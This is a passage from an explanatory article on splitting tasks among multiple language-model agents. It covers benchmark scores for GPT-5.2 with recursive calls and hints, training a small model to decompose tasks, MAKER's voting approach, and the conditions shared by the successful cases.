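|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 | 38.7 |
| With one level of calls | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 | 50.6 |
| With one level of calls and hints | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 65.6 |

Without hints, the system did much better than the model alone in chess and logic but far worse in mathematics and computer science. With hints, it did better in every subject. The model could therefore do most of the parts of the mathematics and computer science problems, but it needed help to find them. Some of the gain in chess and logic may have come from the system's ability to run code, which the model alone lacked.

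Models may get better at splitting tasks with training. Zhang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of a larger model using their method. Its scores on the four tasks with long inputs improved by a median of 28%, although the examples came from other kinds of task. Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version of MAKER in which agents propose ways to split a problem and other agents vote on the proposals. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but multiplication already has exact rules for splitting the problem and combining the results.

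Three conditions recur in the successful cases. Somebody knew a good split before most of the work began, the parts were easy to check, and each agent needed little information from the others. In the Bun translation, the existing files and architecture provided the split, the compiler and tests checked the parts, and the agents shared a short guide and a table. MAKER had no outside check, but each move was simple enough for a vote to replace one. The share-trading agents passed only a few figures to one another, and their final comparison followed an exact rule.

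Anthropic's research system meets these conditions less fully, because its lead agent chooses the split and nobody has a complete list of what the workers should find. It partly compensates by using more tokens. The main model in Zhang and colleagues' system also chooses its own split, and does this best when the same small operation must be repeated on every entry in a list.

In the clearest successes, people who understood the whole task decided how to split it. Someone had to devise the Hanoi strategy, the researchers designed the procedure for the share-trading problems, and Sumner and his colleagues had spent years building Bun. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be split this way, or have a split that would take too much computation to find.
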